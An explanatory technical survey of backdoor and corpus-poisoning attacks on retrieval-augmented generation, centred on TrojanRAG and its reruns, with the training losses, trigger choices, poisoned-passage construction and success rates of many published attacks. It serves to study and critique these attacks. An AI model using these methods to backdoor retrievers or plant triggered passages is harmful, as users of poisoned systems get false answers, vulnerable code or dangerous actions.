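# Joint Retriever–Generator Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

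## How retrieval and generation can be attacked together

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a corpus and gives them to a language model as context for answering a question. The corpus may be Wikipedia, a hospital's records or a company's help pages. Patrick Lewis and colleagues described the method in 2020, and it has since become a common way to give a language model facts that are newer or more private than its training data. Anyone who can influence which passages the model receives, or how it uses them, can also influence the answer.

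A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a system and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase or topic. In a RAG system, an attacker can backdoor the retriever, which chooses passages, or the generator, the language model that writes an answer from the question and those passages. A joint attack aims to control both steps, so that the trigger causes the retriever to return passages the attacker chose and the generator to act on them.

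### One question, from encoder to answer

*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the question "What is the email address for customer support?" as an example of a target. A system that hasn't been attacked has to find the answer in the company's help pages.

Before any question arrives, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage in the corpus into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a database stores the vectors. The encoder is trained to give related texts vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the system encodes it too, using either the same network or a second one trained alongside it. Systems that retrieve passages this way are called dense retrievers. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending RAG systems, names DPR and Contriever as standard ones.

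The retriever then scores each passage $p$ against the question $q$. A usual choice is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(q,p)=\frac{f_Q(q)\cdot f_P(p)}{\lVert f_Q(q)\rVert\,\lVert f_P(p)\rVert}$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_P$ encode questions and passages. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The retriever ranks the passages in the corpus $\mathcal{D}$ by this score and keeps the $k$ highest, called the top-k. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang et al., 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, denotes this set by $R(q,\mathcal{D})$.

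Next, the system builds a prompt from the question, the top-k passages and standing instructions $I$, such as an instruction to keep the answer short. The generator $F$ then produces the answer, $y=F(q,R(q,\mathcal{D}),I)$, using both the passages and what it learned in training. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the same sequence into eight smaller steps and places corpus tampering at the step where the system encodes the passages.

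Two details of this process help an attacker. First, the score measures how close two vectors are, not whether a passage is true or who wrote it. Second, the generator receives the full text of every passage in the top $k$, even the lowest-ranked, and nothing from the passages below. If a planted passage with a fraudulent support address ranks in the top $k$, the generator receives the wrong address, perhaps alongside the right one.

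### How a retriever learns what matches

Nobody writes the matching rule by hand. Developers collect questions, pair each with a passage that answers it, and adjust the encoder's weights until true pairs score higher than mismatched ones. This is contrastive training. Its standard loss, for a single question, is

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(q,p^{+})/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s(q,p^{+})/\tau\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(q,p^{-}_{j})/\tau\big)}$$

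The passage $p^{+}$ matches the question, and the $N$ passages $p^{-}_{j}$ are mismatches, often taken from other questions in the same training batch. The exponentials make every score positive, so the fraction is the matching passage's share of the total. The loss is near 0 when this share is near 1 and grows without limit as the share approaches 0.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a gap in scores affects the loss. Suppose the match scores 0.8 and a single mismatch scores 0.7. With $\tau=0.1$, the match has 73% of the total and the loss is about 0.31. With $\tau=0.05$, its share rises to 88% and the loss drops to about 0.13.

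Differentiating the loss shows where training applies its pressure. If $\pi_j$ is the share that mismatch $j$ currently takes, and $\pi_+$ the share of the match, then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s(q,p^{-}_{j})}=\frac{\pi_j}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s(q,p^{+})}=-\frac{1-\pi_+}{\tau}$$

Each update therefore lowers the scores of the highest-scoring mismatched passages the most, and barely affects passages that are already far from the query. The high-scoring mismatches would otherwise occupy the top-k.

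The formula does not require $p^{+}$ to be a good answer. An attacker who controls the training can use a planted passage as $p^{+}$ whenever the question contains the trigger, leave the other pairs unchanged, and train as usual. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which attacks search agents that retrieve over several rounds, writes the combined objective as $\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$. The clean term preserves normal retrieval, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. In one version, the passage used as $p^{+}$ is irrelevant and crowds out the evidence the agent needs.

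### Backdoors and poisoned corpora

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, treats a backdoor as a rule implanted in the model, with behaviour on clean input left as it was. It traces the idea to work by Geigel in 2013, who embedded a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a particular sequence. The usual recipe for a language model appears in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). The attacker picks a trigger $t$ and a function $g(x,t)$ that applies it to an input $x$, then builds a poisoned dataset

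$$D_{\text{poison}}=\{(g(x_j,t),\,y^{*}_{j})\}_{j=1}^{N_p}$$

in which every triggered input comes with the response $y^{*}_{j}$ that the attacker wants. Training on this set together with clean data gives a model that behaves normally until the trigger shows up. For a retriever, the wanted response is a ranking with a planted passage near the top instead of a piece of text.

Researchers have used writing styles, grammatical patterns and fragments scattered across a conversation as backdoor triggers, as well as odd strings of characters. In RAG, the trigger can also be in a retrieved passage, which means the user doesn't type it and may never see it.

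Corpus poisoning means adding planted passages to the corpus while leaving both models unchanged. It needs far less access than retraining, since many systems index public web pages that outsiders can edit. Tran and colleagues list corpus poisoning and backdoors as separate mechanisms because a backdoor activates only on a trigger. The categories overlap, however, because poisoning can produce this triggered behaviour. The attack in *Phantom* (2024) changes neither model. It tunes the text of a planted passage so that the passage enters the top-k when the query contains the trigger and stays out otherwise. Tran and colleagues themselves classify this attack as a "test-time" backdoor.

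### Two conditions for a targeted attack

An attacker who wants one particular output has to get two things to happen. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DisarmRAG*, a study of attacks that use retrieved instructions to suppress a model's checks on its sources, set them out: the planted passage must come up for the chosen question, and it must then lead the language model to the chosen answer. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which extends corpus poisoning to systems that retrieve images as well as text, uses the names "retrieval condition" and "generation condition". With $P^{*}$ for the planted passages, $q^{*}$ for the attacked question and $y^{*}$ for the output sought, they read

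$$R(q^{*},\mathcal{D}\cup P^{*})\cap P^{*}\neq\varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad F\big(q^{*},R(q^{*},\mathcal{D}\cup P^{*}),I\big)=y^{*}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions that yield the attacker's output. If that output never appears without the planted passage, the rate splits into a product:

$$\text{ASR}=\Pr(\text{planted passage in the top-}k)\times\Pr(y^{*}\mid\text{planted passage in the top-}k)$$

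PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024, plants passages that each have two parts, one to get the passage retrieved and another to steer the answer. According to *TRIS*, five such passages per question are enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

Either factor can make an attack fail. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models that make driving decisions so that a trigger word in a retrieved passage set off a dangerous action. An attack succeeded if the model made the attacker's predefined decision. On nuScenes, a driving dataset, they tied the planted passages to a fairly ordinary scene with a gray trash bin, and the ASR was 35.5%. It was 100% when counting only the cases in which the planted passage was retrieved. Both figures were the same for GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2, as one would expect if only the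 retriever limited the ASR. A rarer scene, a red Mazda with its hazard lights on, made the passages much easier to match. With that scene, the end-to-end ASR in the HighwayEnv simulator was 100% for GPT-3.5, 96.8% for LLaMA2 and 95.2% for PaLM2.

An attack can still fail at generation after its passages are retrieved. Dai and colleagues tested passages made with GASLITE, a method that tunes text against a retriever, and the retriever returned them every time. But the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 90% to 47% when the system's instructions asked the model to check the passages and use real-world knowledge instead of asking for a short answer.

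A backdoor must also go unnoticed when the trigger is absent. In that case, the planted passages should remain outside the top-k, or the generator should answer as if they were harmless. Researchers check this by measuring clean performance, which is how well the attacked system answers questions without the trigger. A poisoned retriever that returned the attacker's passages for every question would satisfy the retrieval condition, but the attack would soon be noticed.

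### What "joint" refers to

Papers in this area use the word "joint" for several different arrangements, and comparing their results without noticing this leads to confusion.

"Joint" often describes a single planted passage that must both be retrieved and influence the generated answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes joint retrieval and generation requirements and limits the attacker to one document per target question. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) jointly optimizes retrieval, influence on the answer and fluency, so that its documents attract less suspicion. Both attacks poison the corpus without changing the models. *Joint-GCG* also produces text to plant, but it writes that text by combining gradients from the retriever and the generator. These gradients show how a small change in the words would shift a model's output.

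Other attacks coordinate changes to two parts of the system. *PR-Attack* (2025) pairs planted passages with an altered prompt and treats the search for the best pair as a bilevel problem, in which one optimization is nested inside another.

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is the design most closely associated with the phrase "joint backdoor", but it fits none of these descriptions well. It trains a retriever to match several triggers to planted passages and leaves the generator's weights frozen. The joint element is its initial objective, which scores the whole pipeline by adding the number of clean questions the generator answers correctly to the number of triggered questions it answers with the attacker's text. This count has no usable gradient, and Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the language model only through its public interface. They therefore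 replace the full objective with a contrastive loss on the retriever and influence the generator indirectly, through the passages it receives.

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) repeats the term "joint backdoor attack" for TrojanRAG, whereas the survey by Tran and colleagues classifies it as a retriever backdoor. Their classification is the better guide to what a defender should inspect, because a scan of the generator's weights would find nothing. TrojanRAG still counts as a joint attack in the broad sense, because Cheng and colleagues write the planted passages to produce the target answer.

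In the strictest sense, a joint backdoor would alter the weights of both the retriever and the generator. Ten literature searches in late 2026, nine of a preprint server and one of the open web, found no published attack that does this, though such a small search may have missed an obscure example. The closest designs alter the generator's weights but not the retriever's. Jiao and colleagues also put trigger words in the corpus, but they only send queries to the retriever. *RAGLeak* (2026) alters only the generator, so that a triggered query makes it reproduce the retrieved documents in encoded form. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) has a similar aim and also relies on poisoned fine-tuning of the language model.

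The difficulty and effort of attacking the generator probably explain much of the gap. Cheng and colleagues give several reasons for leaving it alone: commercial models are available only through an interface, tampering with their weights invites scrutiny, and routine updates may wipe out a backdoor. A well-written passage can often steer the output of an unaltered generator, so changing the generator's weights as well as the retriever's would add much work for an uncertain gain.

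### What each design alters, and the access it needs

Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, in *Your RAG is Unfair*, design a retriever backdoor to bias answers about social groups. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) studies such backdoors in programming assistants that retrieve code.

| What the attacker alters | Design | Output sought |
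|---|---|---|
| Retriever weights and corpus | TrojanRAG, by Cheng and colleagues | False statements, wrong labels, harmful text |
| Retriever weights and corpus | DisarmRAG, by Dai and colleagues | A chosen false answer, with the model's checks suppressed |
| Retriever weights; planted passages optional | CareAttack, by Liu and colleagues | Answers built on malicious passages |
| Retriever weights | *Backdoor in the Loop* | Among others, answers that lack their supporting evidence |
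| Retriever weights (the query encoder) and corpus | BiasRAG, by Bagwe and colleagues | Biased answers about social groups |
| Retriever weights and corpus | *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* | Vulnerable code |
| Prompt and corpus | *PR-Attack* | A chosen answer when the prompt contains the trigger |
| Generator weights and corpus | BALD-RAG, by Jiao and colleagues | Dangerous actions by vehicles and robots |
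| Generator weights | *RAGLeak* | Retrieved documents in encoded form |
| Generator weights | *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* | Retrieved documents, including verbatim text |
| Corpus, with text tuned against both models | *Phantom* | A chosen response to queries with the trigger |
| Corpus, with text tuned against both models | *Joint-GCG* | A chosen answer |
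| Corpus, with text written to serve both stages | *ToxicRAG*, *SilentRetrieval* | A chosen answer |

Security researchers usually grade access as black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, or white-box, where the attacker has the model's internals. For RAG, it is important to also distinguish reading a model's parameters from changing them. Tran and colleagues call both "white-box", but anyone can download an open model and read its parameters, while changing the copy that a victim runs requires a compromised supply chain or a break-in.

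The retriever attacks assume that the victim will install a checkpoint (a file of trained weights) that the attacker has altered. Cheng and colleagues imagine a whole RAG package on a third-party platform, with the planted passages already in its database. In Dai and colleagues' attack, the attacker republishes only the retriever and separately contributes documents that the victim's system later indexes. Liu and colleagues allow for passages that were in the corpus from the start, and *Backdoor in the Loop* assumes the attacker has no write access to the corpus. BiasRAG requires control over the query encoder's pretraining and a way to add documents to the corpus once the system is running. The attack on programming assistants likewise needs both an altered retriever and vulnerable code planted in the corpus. In generator backdoors, the altered checkpoint is a language model. BALD-RAG also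 requires limited write access to the database and the ability to query the retriever, while *RAGLeak* needs neither. *PR-Attack* assumes that a user picks up an altered prompt, perhaps from an online prompt marketplace, and that the attacker can plant passages. The purely textual attacks need a corpus that accepts outside documents, and *Phantom* and *Joint-GCG* also use white-box access to both models to tune the text. Passages made with *Joint-GCG* transfer to models not used in the tuning, which eases that requirement somewhat.

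To show that an altered retriever is a realistic threat, Dai and colleagues point to traffic on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site where text encoders account for over 45% of downloads. One popular encoder, bge-m3, had more than 355 fine-tuned variants and 67 compressed ones, many from little-known publishers. Safe file formats protect users from hidden executable code but not from harmful behaviour stored in the weights. These figures show that developers have plenty of opportunity to install a bad checkpoint, but not that anyone has done so. An attacker who follows the DisarmRAG route must also reach the same victim twice, once with the retriever and once with the documents, which is harder than the download counts suggest. TrojanRAG avoids that problem by packaging the retriever and database together, but the attacker must still persuade someone to adopt both from a stranger.

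## Several triggers in one retriever, each tied to planted passages

TrojanRAG appears to have been the first design to put several triggers into one retriever and tie each to planted passages. Cheng and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University posted it in May 2024. Earlier that year, Quanyu Long and colleagues had backdoored a retriever with one kind of trigger, grammatical mistakes in the question. The TrojanRAG experiments used generators from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the design as a baseline for newer attacks.

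Cheng and colleagues considered three situations. In the first, the attacker types the trigger and then spreads the false answer or corrupts statistics compiled from the system's output. In the second, ordinary users type a common phrase without knowing that it is a trigger. The third is jailbreaking, or getting a language model to produce text that its safety training should prevent. When used for jailbreaking, triggered retrieval raised the share of harmful answers, though the increase varied widely between models.

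### From a trigger to its passages

The attacker first chooses the triggers. For attacks that the attacker will set off in person, Cheng and colleagues insert a rare token, a short letter combination with almost no ordinary use, three times into the question. They expect the token's link to the planted passages to survive if somebody later trains the retriever on clean data. Ordinary users don't type these tokens by accident, so to target them the attacker picks a common phrase such as "Can you tell me" and inserts it once.

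More recent work supports the idea that everyday words can serve as triggers. *Backdoor in the Loop* tested its attack on 90 unmodified questions that happened to contain the trigger word "author". Answer quality, measured by F1 (word overlap with the correct answer), was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. A common trigger reaches more victims but also gives more people a chance to notice that something is wrong.

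To create the planted passages, the attacker draws questions at random from the training set and assigns each a false answer. In the factual tasks, the answer to a triggered question depends on its question word: "Jordan" for "who", "China" for "where" and "2024" for "when". A second language model, GPT-4 by default, then writes short passages for each question that make the assigned answer look correct. If a passage fails to support the answer, the model tries again, and two or three rounds are usually enough. The published counts work out to five planted passages per triggered question in all the factual and classification tasks.

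The attacker then has a language model condense the question, answer and passages into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "China will hold the next Olympic Games". Cheng and colleagues call this a knowledge graph, but they use the summaries as additional text for the retriever to match during training, for clean questions as well as triggered ones. Each summary is probably easy to match because it repeats much of the question and contains little else. In their ablation, retrieval was better with the summaries than without them for both kinds of question.

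### Why the training loss leaves out the generator

Let $Q_c$ be the clean questions with their correct answers $y$, and $Q_p$ the triggered questions $q^{*}$ with the attacker's answers $y^{*}$. The pipeline-wide count that Cheng and colleagues set out to maximize is then

$$\mathcal{O}=\sum_{(q,y)\in Q_c}\mathbb{I}\big[F(q,R(q,\mathcal{D}\cup P^{*}),I)=y\big]+\sum_{(q^{*},y^{*})\in Q_p}\mathbb{I}\big[F(q^{*},R(q^{*},\mathcal{D}\cup P^{*}),I)=y^{*}\big]$$

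The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so both sums depend on what the generator $F$ writes.

Gradient descent can't optimize this count. The count changes only when an answer flips, and a small change to the encoder's weights usually leaves the top-k passages and the answers the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Even a smooth objective would not have helped, because the generator's API returns only text and gradients can't pass back through it.

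Cheng and colleagues therefore train the retriever alone, using the standard contrastive loss with planted passages in the role of the matches. For a triggered question with $M$ planted passages $p^{*}_{m}$ and $N$ mismatches $p^{-}_{j}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(q^{*})=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(q^{*},p^{*}_{m})/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s(q^{*},p^{*}_{m})/\tau\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(q^{*},p^{-}_{j})/\tau\big)}$$

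The formula printed in the TrojanRAG paper omits the first term of the denominator. This is probably a mistake, because without that term the loss could keep falling below zero.

Clean questions go through the same loss with their genuine passages as the matches. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of triggers, the retriever's weights $\theta$ minimize

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\mathcal{R}_c(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{T}|}\mathcal{R}^{\,i}_p(\theta)$$

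where $\mathcal{R}_c$ adds up the losses on clean questions and $\mathcal{R}^{\,i}_p$ the losses on questions with trigger $i$.

A small example shows what the triggered part does. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and a triggered question has one planted passage and one mismatch, the genuine passage. Before training, the planted passage has a similarity of 0.2 to the question and the genuine one 0.7. Dividing by the temperature gives 2 and 7, so

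$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{7}}=\log(1+e^{5})\approx 5.0$$

After training, the similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, and

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{5}}=\log(1+e^{-4})\approx 0.02$$

The planted passage now ranks first. The size of the gradient with respect to its score has shrunk from about 9.9 to 0.18, so the pair barely affects further training.

This may help explain why a small number of triggered questions is enough. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, Cheng and colleagues trained on 58,293 clean questions and 1,200 triggered ones. Suppose every clean pair already fits as well as the trained pair in the example, and every triggered pair fits as badly as the untrained one. The gradients on the scores of the 1,200 triggered matches would then add up to about 11,900, compared with 10,500 for all the clean ones. Real training is messier, but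 new associations initially affect training far out of proportion to their number.

The example compares the planted passage with the genuine one, which is the comparison that matters at query time. Cheng and colleagues instead describe their mismatches as irrelevant passages drawn at random from the corpus. Natural Questions has more than five million passages, so a random draw will almost never include the right answer. Training on such mismatches moves triggered questions towards their planted passages and away from unrelated text, but seldom compares a planted passage directly with the genuine one.

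The loss also doesn't measure how convincing a planted passage is. If the passage ranks first, the loss is equally low whether or not the generator's answer follows it. Any influence the passage has on the answer has to come from its text, which GPT-4 wrote before the retriever's training began.

### Do the triggers interfere with one another?

All the triggers share one set of weights, so training the retriever on one could weaken another or harm clean retrieval. Cheng and colleagues say that their method avoids this through "orthogonal" optimization. In practice, they make the associations simpler to learn by assigning different backdoors to different kinds of question, such as "who" and "where", and giving all the questions within a backdoor the same target answer. The paper also offers a proof and a picture to show that the triggers don't interfere with each other, but neither is convincing.

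The proof treats the questions for different triggers as independent samples and concludes that their covariance is zero. But independent sampling doesn't prevent the tasks from conflicting, because training on two unrelated questions can push the same encoder weights in opposite directions.

For the training part of the proof, Cheng and colleagues assume that each task's loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. They also assume that each update uses only the part of a task's gradient that is orthogonal to the gradients of all the other tasks. To first order, such an update leaves the other tasks' losses unchanged. They conclude from these assumptions that training reaches a point where every task's gradient is close to zero.

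The loss of a neural encoder isn't convex in its weights, and the conclusion doesn't follow even for convex losses. For example, two tasks that share a single weight $\theta$ could have the losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. Both gradients lie along the same line, so neither has an orthogonal part and the weight never moves. No value of $\theta$ could bring both gradients to zero anyway, because the first is zero only at $\theta=1$ and the second only at $\theta=-1$.

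The learning rate is another problem. The proof requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum, but no run length $N$ satisfies both. The rate rises during warm-up and then falls linearly to zero at step $N$. With a peak rate of $\eta$, the steps add up to about $N\eta/2$, which is finite in any real run. If $N$ grows without limit, the sum of the squares, about $N\eta^2/3$, does too.

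The most damaging gap is between the proof and the published algorithm. The algorithm sums the losses and runs ordinary backpropagation, with no step to remove the overlap between the gradients of different triggers. Cheng and colleagues list gradient-level orthogonality as an idea for future research.

Their plots use principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces long vectors to the few directions along which they vary most. Questions with different triggers form separate clusters, away from the clean questions. This shows that the encoder distinguishes the triggers, but two clusters can be well separated without being orthogonal, and a plot of question vectors contains no information about gradients.

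In another experiment, they swapped triggers between backdoors, and the attack still worked well, even with triggers outside the original set. They present this as a strength, since an attacker could find new triggers after the retriever's release. But it is hard to reconcile with a separate association for each trigger. One explanation is that the retriever learned to return planted passages when a question contains something resembling a trigger, and to choose among them based on the question's own wording. The triggers would then seem not to interfere with one another because they are largely interchangeable. Innocent questions could also set off such a loose rule, and tests on ordinary clean questions might miss that.

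Measuring interference directly would require training retrievers on each trigger alone and on all of them together, then comparing the results. *Backdoor in the Loop* can't provide this comparison because its attack on supporting evidence uses a separate checkpoint for each of three triggers.

Two later attacks that edit a retriever for many specific questions treat conflict as a practical problem. Dai and colleagues found that simply adding up the updates for unrelated questions causes severe interference. They borrow a technique called PCGrad from multi-task learning. If $g_k$ is the gradient for question $k$, it becomes

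$$\tilde g_k=g_k-\sum_{j\neq k}\mathbb{I}\big[g_k^{\top}g_j<0\big]\,\frac{g_k^{\top}g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^{2}}\,g_j$$

The correction removes the part of $g_k$ that points against $g_j$ and leaves $g_k$ unchanged when the two gradients do not conflict. The TrojanRAG proof assumes something close to this, but the TrojanRAG algorithm has no such step.

Some interference remained. As the number of attacked questions rose from 5 to 25, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 78% on Natural Questions and from 83% to 78% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Normal retrieval on HotpotQA also worsened: NDCG@100, a standard measure of ranking quality, fell by 0.26 points with one attacked question and by 4.64 points with 25. Liu and colleagues attacked 100 target questions at once. They sorted the questions into groups with few conflicts and projected the groups'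 updates before combining them. Across three datasets, malicious passages filled an average of 4.84 to 5.00 of the top five places.

A retriever can therefore hold many malicious associations if the attacker manages the conflicts. TrojanRAG had only a few triggers and target answers, which is a much easier case, so its triggers may well have coexisted without special treatment.

### What the experiments found

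Cheng and colleagues tested four kinds of task. The factual questions came from Natural Questions, WebQuestions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. For classification they used SST-2, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, and AG News, which sorts news by topic. They took questions about social groups from BBQ and harmful requests from AdvBench. The default retriever was DPR, which returned five passages. The main generators were Vicuna, LLaMA-2, ChatGLM and Gemma, in versions with about 7 billion parameters.

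Their main score, "exact match", is the share of answers that contain the attacker's text anywhere, so an answer that mentions the false claim to reject it would count as a success. The table gives this score for Vicuna on triggered questions, along with the number of triggered questions in the retriever's training data.

| Dataset | Triggered training questions | Share of questions | Unattacked RAG | Rare-token trigger | Phrase trigger |
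|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1,200 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| WebQuestions | 180 | 6.2% | 6.7% | 74.8% | 90.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1,756 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| MS MARCO | 1,800 | 2.7% | 5.7% | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| SST-2 | 350 | 5.0% | 5.3% | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| AG News | 2,500 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 86.3% | 70.7% |

The shares are those that Cheng and colleagues report. For SST-2, their own counts imply about 3.5% instead of 5%.

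On Natural Questions, the attack raised the share of responses giving the attacker's answer from 5% to 90% for Vicuna, from 1.5% to 89.5% for LLaMA-2, and from 2.5% to 76.5% for Gemma. ChatGLM reached 83.5%, but it was already at 57% in the unattacked system, where nothing should have led it to give the attacker's answers. The paper doesn't explain this, so the ChatGLM result on this dataset is hard to interpret.

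HotpotQA's multi-passage questions were harder to attack. Rare-token triggers produced the attacker's answer 74–78% of the time across the four generators, and phrase triggers only 61–67%. Phrases did better than rare tokens on WebQuestions for three of the four models, but its test set seems to have been very small. All the phrase results are multiples of one thirtieth, which is what a 30-question set would produce. At that size, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%.

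The comparison attack used poisoned examples to place a backdoor in the prompt. Averaged over the four generators and six datasets in the table, it scored 20%, while TrojanRAG with rare tokens scored 82%. The gap is 62 points, though Cheng and colleagues describe the average improvement in exact match as over 80%. The gap also varied widely, and with Gemma on AG News it was only 10.4 points, with the prompt backdoor at 75.4% and TrojanRAG at 85.8%.

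Asking the generator to reason step by step didn't protect it. On Natural Questions with rare tokens, the score rose from 90.0% to 96.5% for Vicuna and from 89.5% to 93.5% for LLaMA-2. With phrases, it fell slightly, to 88% for Vicuna and 83% for LLaMA-2. The prompts didn't tell the model to check its sources, so it could reason carefully from a false passage to a false answer. Cheng and colleagues also found strong effects with two other retrievers, BGE and UAE, and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as generators.

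The attack mostly preserved clean performance. Vicuna's exact-match score on clean Natural Questions was 42.0% with an unattacked retriever, 39.3% after training on rare tokens and 43.8% after training on phrases. Across the four generators and six datasets, most losses were about four points or less. But ChatGLM fell from 97.1% to 85.9% on SST-2 with rare tokens, and Gemma fell from 50.5% to 44.3% on Natural Questions with phrases.

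On BBQ, the attacker's answer appeared 94% of the time, averaged over Vicuna and LLaMA-2, while clean questions scored 92%. But half of the training questions (29,250 of 58,500) carried a trigger. Because the retriever was trained on as many triggered questions as clean ones, the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on the same questions at a 2% poisoning rate.

The number of retrieved passages matters as well. With five planted passages per question, the best case for the attacker is that all five outrank everything else. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the system retrieves. Combining the two into an F1 score gives

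$$F_1(k)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{2k}{k+5} & k\le 5\\[2ex] \dfrac{10}{k+5} & k\ge 5\end{cases}$$

The score is 0.33 at $k=1$, peaks at 1 when $k=5$ and drops to 0.67 at $k=10$. In practice, Cheng and colleagues also found that the generator's responses improved and then declined as $k$ grew. Beyond the peak, the additional passages in the prompt are ones the attacker didn't write. Retrieving more passages may therefore weaken the attack, though Cheng and colleagues caution that this is hard to do without hurting clean answers.

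### The control that is missing

The 5% figure comes from a clean retriever searching a clean corpus, and the 90% figure from a backdoored retriever searching a poisoned one. No test paired a clean retriever with the poisoned corpus, so we can't tell how much of the 90% came from training the retriever rather than planting the passages. The prompt backdoor doesn't separate the two effects either, because it plants no passages.

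The altered retriever could account for only a small part of the effect. The planted passages discuss the questions they target, so an unaltered retriever would also rank many of them highly. Before altering anything, Liu and colleagues found an average of 2.65 malicious passages in the top five on Natural Questions, 1.87 on MS MARCO and 4.72 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA average left almost no room for an altered retriever to add more.

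Dai and colleagues ran an experiment close to the missing arm. They tested the black-box form of PoisonedRAG, which puts the question's own words into each planted passage, on Natural Questions with an unmodified retriever. When instructed only to give a short answer, GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer 91% of the time. The passages, retriever and generator all differ from those in the TrojanRAG experiments, so the match with Vicuna's 90% is partly a coincidence. Still, the result shows that planted passages can succeed this often without any change to the retriever.

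Training does add selectivity. A backdoored retriever can return a poisoned passage only when the trigger is present. An ordinary poisoned passage comes up whenever somebody asks the question it targets, so anyone who knows the right answer may notice. Cheng and colleagues give examples of questions that the system answers correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it.

Passages unrelated to the question offer a cleaner test of the backdoor, since a retriever without one would not normally return them. In one experiment, *Backdoor in the Loop* tied a trigger to an existing article about Pavia Cathedral. The original retrievers never returned it in the top three for any of the 1,000 test questions per dataset. After backdoor training, the system retrieved it in every round of search for at least 99.8% of triggered questions, compared with 1.7–2.2% of clean questions. Training alone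 can therefore control what the system retrieves. It is still unclear how much of that control TrojanRAG needed to get its on-topic passages retrieved.

### Later reruns

Dai and colleagues reran TrojanRAG on Natural Questions as a baseline for their own attack, DisarmRAG, which edits the retriever to return an instruction passage for chosen questions. Their conditions were tougher than the original study's. In the system instructions, they told the generator to check whether the passages seemed trustworthy and to draw on real-world knowledge. They counted an attack as successful only if the response contained the attacker's answer and not the correct one. They also used GPT-4o mini as the generator and false passages in the style of PoisonedRAG.

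They trained the retriever to return false passages, an instruction passage, or both. The table shows results for both kinds of trigger. The F1 score measures how well the system retrieved the false passages.

| Trained to retrieve | Trigger | Instruction passage in top 5 | F1 for false passages | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False passages | Rare token | – | 100% | 41% |
| False passages | Phrase | – | 100% | 42% |
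| Instruction passage | Rare token | 100% | 67.8% | 62% |
| Instruction passage | Phrase | 100% | 71.4% | 65% |
| Both | Rare token | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| Both | Phrase | 0% | 100% | 41% |

With false passages as the target, the version closest to the original, TrojanRAG succeeded 41–42% of the time, compared with 94% for DisarmRAG. TrojanRAG's retrieval was perfect, so all its failures happened at generation. The scoring was stricter and the instructions had changed, so this is not a failed replication, but it does show that the original results depended on generators that treated the passages as true.

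The rerun also gives some evidence about the missing control. Under the same instructions, PoisonedRAG with an unmodified retriever had an F1 of 96% for its false passages and an attack success rate of 39%. Training the retriever to return false passages raised the F1 to 100% and the success rate by two or three points. With 100 test questions, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. However, these passages already contained the question's wording, so the backdoor had little room to improve retrieval. It might contribute more when the passages are harder to find.

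The results for instruction passages support the same conclusion. Dai and colleagues trained the retriever only to find the instruction, yet false passages still reached an F1 of about 70%. The maximum was 80%, because the instruction took one of the five places. The retriever selected the false passages mostly because they were relevant to the query.

When the retriever had to learn both targets, the instruction no longer appeared in the top five. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a weaker learning signal. A false passage already resembles the question, whereas an instruction has no topical connection to it, so the retriever learns to retrieve the false passage more easily. The limit of five results also explains the outcome, since an F1 of 100% means that the five false passages filled every place. The two targets, which shared one trigger, therefore interfered with each other by competing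 for places in the top five. The original experiments could not have revealed this, because all the passages for a triggered question supported the same answer.

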